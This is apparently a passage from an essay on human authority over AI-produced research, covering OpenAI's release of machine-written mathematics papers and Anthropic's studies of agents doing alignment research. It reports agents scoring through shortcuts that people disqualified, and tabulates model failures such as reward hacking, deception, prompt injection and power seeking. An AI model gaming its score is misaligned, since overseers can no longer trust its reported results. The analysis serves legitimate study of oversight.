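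The writing also slowed readers down. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a higher opinion of the papers he looked at, which cited other authors more fully. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious, in the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

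Even finding the relevant papers took work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the abstracts, in a guide of about 40 pages, was overwhelming. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields, and marks the families that have a Lean proof with a badge. From the badges, a reader can see where she can rely on Lean's kernel and where she has to do the checking herself.

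24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, gave one of the headline results to GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, which dismissed it as a serious hallucination. GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker than the model that produced the result, so its verdict would be weak evidence whether favourable or not.

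A Lean proof does not always verify the accompanying manuscript either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem still stands, but someone who studies the paper to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

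### What a proof is for

Besides the errors and the prose, many mathematicians objected that a correct proof does only half its job if nobody understands it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, had set out this view in June. It says that a proof makes a conclusion certain and also shows why it is true. It adds that named authors take credit for a proof and answer for its correctness, and that in principle nobody needs proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow it. When mathematicians use automated tools, the declaration leaves responsibility for the result "exclusively with the human authors".

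The October manuscripts don't fit this picture well. OpenAI described them as raw research data, not finished papers, and warned that some of the results without formal proofs could have flaws. It promised to fix or withdraw faulty manuscripts. That makes the company answerable for the collection, but it doesn't provide a person who can explain and defend the details of a proof.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal made a related argument in an open letter, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other mathematicians had signed it. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for insight. Famous problems served as landmarks because, when people solved them, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying those ideas until a student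 could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies which treat the problems as tests for their models will collect the solutions and skip this later work.

The argument depends on whether mathematicians can have a solution without gaining insight from it. They can for a single theorem, as when Commelin's team checked Scholze's proof without fully understanding it. It is less clear that a whole profession can, because OpenAI published proofs and not just a list of which conjectures are true, so people can extract whatever ideas the proofs contain. The signatories accept that AI could deepen mathematical study, but reply that ideas have no effect unless mathematicians are willing to develop them, and that a flood of solutions uses up those mathematicians' time.

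Terence Tao, one of the signatories, has also compared good open problems to a non-renewable resource. Willison (2026) quotes his worry that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. The same page quotes Jake Boggan, a former student of graph theory who had worked on Barnette's conjecture, on and off, for 24 years. When he saw it in OpenAI's list, he wrote that the news made him "sad in a far-off way". His reaction illustrates the letter's claim that a problem is more than a question awaiting an answer.

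The Association for Human Mathematics went furthest. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the association called for mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and said that posting over 700 files at once demonstrates power, not science. It objected to human checking beginning only after a company has presented a mass of machine-written text. A boycott would deny OpenAI free expert labour, but the results would remain online, and those who withdrew would leave the checking to others.

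### The case for publishing

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to look weaker over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Geometric constructions gave way to symbols, and later to numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a twentieth-century theorem, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's proof, and he sees nothing wrong with that.

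The comparison holds for length but not for how well people understood the work at the start. Nobody has absorbed the whole classification, but each part had an author who could explain it. For many of the October manuscripts, the village starts with no one who understands any part. Nguyen's reply still holds if mathematicians join the effort, and some were eager to. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era and surpassed even the Navier–Stokes result. A researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, called it "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history".

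OpenAI justified publishing the results by saying that they would enable further progress. It also said that it must keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for scientists, and that it was working towards releasing the model. A commercial motive is also easy to see. But OpenAI had already announced, in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. Withholding the results could have left a doctoral student working on one of those problems unaware that it had been solved.

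Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This would have held back the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew. It would also have left people working for longer on problems that the model had already solved, although OpenAI could have published a list of those problems while it finished the formal proofs. Townsend's order seems better than OpenAI's, provided the list comes out at once.

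### What the Advisory Group asked for

OpenAI took advice before the release. It had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine unpaid members, including Edward Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. Hairer had signed the medallists' letter, and Gowers had published his reasons for not signing it.

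The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, a week before the release. It recommends that a mathematician who fully understands an AI-assisted result should publish it in the normal way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, it asks more of the company:

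| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Carried on, and announced three more results on 26 October |
| Cite the sources of related ideas and write readable papers | Left the quality very uneven, and promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, where earlier versions stay public, and said it was exploring alternatives |
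| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning for 372 families and an average for the computing |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Formalised about two in five main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Gave the number of problems attempted, but not a list of the failures |
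| Support human understanding, with independent bodies distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, without giving dates |

The group declined to grade the release and left that to the mathematical community. This annoyed the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, who wrote in *Slopocalypse* that nobody was better placed to judge than the group, and that OpenAI had "completely ignored" its advice. "Completely" is unfair, since OpenAI partly followed several recommendations, but it rejected the first one outright and left out some of what a checker would most want.

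Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that Sutherland objects to claims nobody else can replicate. This matters less for the theorems than it would in chemistry, because a reader can check a proof without running the model again, but it matters a great deal for judging the model. Sutherland also wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model fails at random or always on problems that need a certain kind of idea. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

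The group has no power over any company, so it could shape the release only by persuasion. Its members don't need OpenAI's permission to judge a manuscript for themselves, and neither does any other mathematician, but they do need to be able to read it. One of the three results OpenAI announced on 26 October was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists said they first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. Until they release it, other people can judge it only by how much they trust OpenAI and the five physicists.

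### Simplifying and strengthening AI-found proofs

Some researchers have taken an AI system's proof and made it their own. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest way to connect a network. To link a set of towns with cable, an engineer can sort the possible connections by price and keep adding the cheapest one that does not close a loop. But with a million possible connections, sorting alone takes roughly 20 million comparisons. For decades computer scientists had looked for a method that uses no randomness and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of connections, and the new paper gives one.

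The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The three verified, simplified and clarified the argument, and put their names to it. They had not thought of it themselves but could defend it, which meets the Leiden Declaration's demand for human responsibility, though it is an odd basis for credit.

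*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, simplifies and strengthens a proof found by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious method goes through the pairs and looks for the number that would cancel each one, which takes about n² steps for n numbers. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent 2, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. The model's proof showed that the assumption is false, and the exponent is now 1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even if each step took the same time, but it removes the support for every argument that relied on the assumption. The paper also disproves a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between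 all pairs of places in a network.

Strengthening a proof is better evidence of understanding than summarising it. Someone can paraphrase an argument line by line without seeing which lines matter, but getting a better exponent requires knowing which step loses the most and what could replace it. In both cases the researchers were also specialists dealing with a single result, whereas OpenAI released 372 families in an evening.

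The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have tried to require everyone who submits a paper to understand it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers each, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665.

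A video is a weak test, since an author can read out a script that a model wrote. Questions from a live audience are harder to prepare for, which is one reason the Advisory Group wants authors to give talks. *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes a faculty group's proposal that is closer to an oral examination. The group urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the findings of 32 mathematicians who met in October, also calls for new ways to evaluate research. It recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the libraries of definitions, and acknowledges that the changes may temporarily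 increase the burden on staff.

### Accepting what nobody can explain

A Lean proof lets mathematicians keep their authority over whether a theorem is true, even if they cannot explain it. If a manuscript has neither a Lean proof nor an explanation, mathematicians who accept it are relying on OpenAI's track record, as a drug developer relies on AlphaFold's.

That record is still thin. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, about 2 per cent, within a day, but that counts only the problems found by then. Formalising the manuscripts in Lean could give a better figure. Because OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public, anyone can count how many manuscripts needed repairs before they passed Lean's checks. If 5 of the next 50 did, readers might expect about a tenth of the others to need repairs too. That estimate would be too low if OpenAI formalised the easiest papers first.

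Whether it is enough to understand a result after it has been proved depends on what people do in the meantime. For a single result, it hardly matters whether the proof or the understanding comes first. Khanna, Putterman and Song, for example, published only once they had worked through the proof. The order matters when others build on a result before anyone has explained it, because an error would also undermine their papers. It also matters if results arrive faster than people can absorb them. If AI companies published 400 results a year and mathematicians digested 100, the backlog would grow by 300 a year, and most of the results would never be understood. Mathematicians would then have to choose which results deserve an explanation, and it would help to know already what each one is about.

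Control over the choice of questions is harder to recover afterwards. The Leiden Declaration warns that people may come to favour problems because machines can solve them, over problems that experts consider deep. OpenAI's 4,000 problems do not show that this has happened, and many of them came from mathematicians. But the company decided which to attempt, and mathematicians learned of the choice when they saw the answers.

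Mathematicians could still overturn these results at the evaluation stage, by finding a gap in a published manuscript or a mismatch in its formal statement, and at the inference stage, by refusing to build on a proof that nobody had checked or explained. They had little influence over development, because OpenAI chose the problems and did not share the model.

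## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Unlike the mathematicians who read OpenAI's manuscripts, the human researchers chose the problem and the test themselves. The agents did most of the remaining work, including proposing the methods, choosing the experiments and running them. The studies are therefore directly relevant to the argument that scientists stay central because they develop the methods.

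### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train chatbots partly by having people judge the answers. One day people may have to train a system that is better than they are at the tasks they are judging. Researchers can't run that experiment yet, so they substitute a small language model for the human teacher. The small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision.

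A student that only copied its teacher would learn the teacher's mistakes too, but the student may already know enough to recognise them. If someone fluent in French learned to mark essays by studying a beginner's marking, she would soon work out that the beginner was trying to penalise bad grammar, and would notice errors the beginner had missed.

In the first study, from April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with about half a billion adjustable weights and a student with about four billion. The main task was to read two chatbot replies and predict which one people had preferred. They scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

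PGR = (S − T) / (C − T)

T is the teacher's score, S is the student's score after learning from the teacher's labels, and C is the same student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a gap of 20 points. A method that brings the student to 64.6 per cent recovers 4.6 of those points, a PGR of 0.23. One that brings it to 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97. If the student scores below 60 per cent, the PGR is negative.

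Two of the researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The researchers then gave the task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and could train models, share findings with the others, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

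The agents had advantages over the two people. If the two people worked ten hours a day, they put in 140 hours between them, less than a fifth of the agents' total. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues accept that this made the test more like practice material. Some agents also scored through shortcuts, which people found and disqualified. The 0.97 is therefore strong evidence that agents can raise a score quickly, but weaker evidence that they had found a better way to train students in general.

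### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers tested the two best methods on new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of computer code were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much weaker for code.

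They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems. The method combines the student's preferences before training with an estimate of how often the teacher is wrong about similar examples. If the teacher prefers reply A, but the student strongly prefers reply B and the teacher is often wrong about such pairs, the method shifts the label towards B. On the company's data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the half-point gain was within the noise.

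Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the student only to pick a letter was too crude a way to question it. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it scored 0.78 on the original task, so the trial may not have included the method that reached 0.97. Either way, the researchers could reject the claim that the method they tested helps at production scale because they had tried it and measured the gain.

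### "Alien science"

Wen and colleagues use "alien science" to describe a future in which agents discover ideas that people would not have considered and may not be able to check. An idea can be unfamiliar without being hard to check, and the two problems affect human authority differently.

Overlap Density, one of the methods they call alien, is only unfamiliar, since a reader can follow the reasoning even if she would never have thought of it. The student model turns each training example into a long list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together. The method then ranks the examples by how well the teacher's label matches the labels of their neighbours, along with a few other signals, and trains the student on the best half. It favours matching labels because a label that disagrees with all its neighbours is probably a mistake. The method had a PGR of 0.75.

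Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with such ideas themselves would have. But they expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for outcomes. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing" (repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that raise a score). This would bring Humphreys's anthropocentric predicament into alignment research, because people would have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Wen and colleagues propose training agents to produce work that people can read.

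People could still test a method they didn't understand, but they would first have to think of a possible problem, as with a classifier that relies on a hidden shortcut. Someone who reads that a method rewards confident answers will think to check whether the model's answers still express uncertainty, but would have no particular reason to check after seeing only the score.

### Ten alignment failures

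The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested agents on a more practical job. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each behaviour, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model.

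Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and posted the result where the others could read it. They were not allowed to use benchmark data or to have the small model imitate a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered on each benchmark:

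closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each benchmark is scored by the fraction of the gap a method closes between the model's score before training and a perfect score of 1. The combined score for one failure is the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them and takes the matching root. Suppose a method raises three benchmarks from 0.5 to 0.8, from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.6 to 0.64. It closes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 of the three gaps. The product of these fractions is 0.03, and its cube root is about 0.31. If the third benchmark had not moved, the combined score would have been zero, whereas an ordinary average would have been 0.37. An agent therefore cannot do well by improving two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

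The results varied widely between failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
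| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

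### Held-out benchmarks and staged conversations

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept back one benchmark that had to test the same underlying fault in a different setting. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection, for example, put the model in charge of software tools. They stored this data under a separate user account that the agents' programs could not read. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

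They also ran behavioural audits with a tool called Petri. One AI model invents a situation that might lead the trained model to misbehave and talks to it for one, three or five turns. A judge, also an AI model, then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

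This is better evidence than the April scores because the agents were not optimizing against the held-out benchmarks or the audits. The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, but they did not use the audit results to select anything.

In a further trial, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best method, which used around 2,400 training examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also note that the result covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

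### Twenty-eight experienced researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose training methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

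The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap on deception, while the agents' best methods averaged 85 per cent over several runs. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

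Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a result and the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50 per cent of the gap, but each measurement is typically off by 3 points in either direction. The best will appear to close about 58 per cent. This bias is too small to explain most of the agents' lead on deception. The lack of revision probably matters more, since few researchers get a training method right the first time.

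In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether people could help by choosing where the agents started. In each of 30 runs, they gave the agents one human idea to implement faithfully and then improve on. In another 30, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams explored more kinds of methods at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and their results were no better.

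In April, by contrast, directions from people had helped. Each agent had started with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that look inside a model. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the two people had. The results may differ because the August agents began by reading a survey of published methods, but this is a guess, since the two studies also differed in the task, the model and the kind of direction people gave.

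The survey also limits what the August result shows about human ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that both groups of agents read the same literature, so the experiment tests only whether it helps to have a person set the direction. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that people had published. People therefore strongly influenced the methods without choosing any of them. When the researchers accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the benchmark scores stayed about the same or improved. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

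### Papers frozen before the results

Across all the runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, far too many for anyone to check by rerunning them. So Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper before it trained anything. The paper had to explain the idea and the reasons for it, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the training objective and the data, without any results. The system then froze the text and published it unchanged beside the score, so the agent could not invent a better-sounding reason afterwards. Medical researchers register clinical trial plans for a similar purpose.

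The paper on the best deception method shows what a person can learn this way. The untrained model can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but may agree with a document that claims it is Sydney. Training it to contradict such documents could teach it to contradict everything. So the agent built pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which was true in one and false in the other, and trained the model to affirm the true claim and correct the false one. A researcher can see why this might work and think of ways it might fail, such as on claims the model itself gets wrong.

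The frozen paper shows what the agent proposed and why, but not that the method worked for that reason. To find out, someone has to remove or change one part at a time, as Chen and colleagues did for sycophancy. When they restricted the agents to ordinary training on example answers but let them build any data they liked, the best method closed about 5 per cent of the gap, compared with 26 per cent for unrestricted agents. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training objective rather than the choice of data.

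The method had to pass two AI checks before the training run. One model read the code to see whether it broke the rules. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Any change to the code required fresh approval.

### What a model adds by checking another model

Comparing the papers with their code makes the papers much more useful, because a person can then read a few closely with some confidence that they describe what the agents did. Without this check, if a paper said that all the training data came from the small model itself, a reader would have to search the code to confirm it. Reading all 1,601 papers would take about 400 hours at fifteen minutes each, and reading the code would take far longer.

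How much confidence the check deserves depends on how good the checking model is. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and checked the code against the rules, so the checker may share the agents' biases, a problem Engelhardt warned of when one model is asked twice. Unlike Lean's kernel, a language model also classifies a difference as "material" or not by a process that nobody can follow.

People can still measure how reliable such a checker is. They could plant 40 papers in its queue, each misdescribing its code in a known way, and count how many it rejects. If it catches 38, they have grounds to rely on it for those kinds of errors. They could also read the code for a random sample of approved methods. They could then treat the checker like any other opaque instrument they have tested. Without such tests, a second model makes errors less likely, but people can't tell by how much.

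### Choosing experiments

The agents in both studies chose their own experiments, a skill that scientists often regard as a matter of experience and taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the ability to choose experiments separately. A model or a human expert described experiments in words, and a fixed AI model wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so programming skill made little difference. The eight tasks were typical of AI development, such as selecting training data, and each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

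Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. They measured efficiency by the computing time needed to reach a given score, so a model that needed 20 hours when the expert needed 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months.

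The lead does not extend to every part of the job. In the best human runs, researchers began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. This matters for authority because a researcher who mistakes noise for progress cannot judge her own result, however efficiently she chooses the next experiment.

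Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to work out their own measure of progress. This roughly halved the models' efficiency, though with four tasks the drop could be chance. The experts had not faced this harder version, so the comparison understates how the models would do against people who had. The drop still suggests that agents depend heavily on being given a clear score.

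None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human submissions. About 72 per cent of the human submissions combined existing techniques, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent modified a technique.

### Choosing problems

TasteVal gave the models their problems, so it does not show whether they could choose good ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to this in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Safety researchers had already rated the proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences on 77 per cent.

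The researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals in pairs. Agreement rose to 77 per cent after discussion, and after Baig and colleagues had kept only the pairs with confident judgements and a large difference in score. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Only carrying out both proposals would show who was right. For now, people seem better than models at choosing problems, but the evidence is a small set of preferences and doesn't include outcomes.

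### What people kept and what they handed over

The two studies divided the work as follows:

| Decision | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem to work on | People | People |
| How to measure success | People | People, mostly using existing benchmarks |
| What the agents may not do | People | People |
| Where to start | People, in vague terms | Agents, except in the comparison runs |
| Which methods and experiments to try | Agents | Agents |
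| Whether a method kept to the rules | People, after the runs | Other AI models |
| Which new data to test on | People | People |

The agents created the methods and ran most of the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Styger and colleagues that people cannot outsource the creation and testing of outputs. The tasks people kept are closer to those Engelhardt says a scientist should not delegate, such as posing the problem and specifying the checks.

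People had good reason to let the agents choose methods. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers, and the agents' methods scored better. The researchers lost little authority, because choosing a method is a form of influence rather than epistemic authority. A researcher has to test whether a training method works even if she designed it, and she can run the same test on someone else's method, as scientists already do with methods from other laboratories.

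The important human contribution to development was therefore the benchmarks and rules, because they let people reject a method. Wen and colleagues similarly thought that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing ideas to designing evaluations.

### Whether a benchmark keeps people in authority

Researchers who choose a benchmark can use it to reject a training method they have never read, just as a teacher who writes a multiple-choice exam still decides who passes when a machine marks it. The teacher understands the questions, knows why each answer is right, and can look at a student's paper if a result seems odd.

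In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". The revision is more accurate because fallible people decided what counts as deception and which questions to ask about it, so their mistakes can persist in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. This would catch a badly flawed benchmark, but if 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would include none of the errors about 28 per cent of the time.

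A benchmark can also cover too little of the problem. To test this, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. People who saw only the first score would have accepted a method that did not solve the problem. They can judge a method much better from three to five benchmarks, plus one that the agents never see.

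An AI researcher that can test its methods on the same benchmark 150 times may also raise its scores without finding better methods. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking for two failures, using a ten-point scale on which lower is better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the ranking, and further gains on the benchmark made little or no difference to behaviour in the audits. With four methods for each of two failures, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that small differences at the top of the ranking mean little.

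Grading may also involve judgement. Some of the benchmarks use fixed rules, such as matching an answer, which leave the machine nothing to decide. Others have a language model grade free-form replies, as the Petri audits do. A person who writes "mostly refuses but gives some help" into the grading scheme still needs to know how the model applies those words, which she can find out by grading a sample of the same conversations herself and comparing the results. Without that check, she has defined the grades but doesn't know whether the model assigns them correctly.

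The check on the models' general abilities shows why people should keep reviewing the rules they wrote. The rule disqualified a method only if the trained model was clearly worse than the original on one of three benchmarks. Because each benchmark had only a few hundred questions, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. The best methods all reduced the models' ability to follow detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten failures, but the rule accepted them all. Chen and colleagues report this and say the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged. A company that needs its chatbot to follow instructions could reasonably reject a method that the rule accepted.

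Benchmarks cover only failures that someone has thought to measure. Anthropic says the ten failures are narrow compared with those in production, some of which may be too rare or recent to have a benchmark. It also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Many alignment questions have no clear measure of success, so people cannot rely on a program to grade the results as confidently as they can with a benchmark.

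People could overturn these results by testing the methods on data and in conversations that the agents had not optimized for. When drawing conclusions, they could refuse to treat better scores on ten failures as proof that a model is safe. During development, they could reject a benchmark or tighten a rule, but this only let them influence the methods, most of which the agents proposed and other AI models checked.

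## Safety assessments built from AI-generated research

In Anthropic's two studies, AI agents worked to improve scores that people had chosen. A company deciding whether to release a new AI system most needs to know how likely the system is to be safe, and no score measures that. Someone has to weigh all the evidence and make an estimate, which alignment researchers call an overall safety assessment. Some of these researchers want AI systems to do most of the research behind the assessments, so that each generation of AI helps show that the next one is safe.

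### The case for handing over the research

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, made an early case for this in 2022. Nobody yet knows how to align a system much more intelligent than people, so Leike proposed that researchers first build a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. Researchers would then mostly check its proposals, which should be easier than coming up with them, as it was with the elliptic-curve seeds.

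In April 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, added that a system that only matches the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to make safe than a superintelligence. So if people could align a superintelligence without help, they could also build this weaker system and use its help. Even if they could not, they might still be able to build the weaker system. Carlsmith also points out that developers expect to automate the research that makes AI more capable, so safety research will fall behind if it still depends on a small number of people working at human speed.

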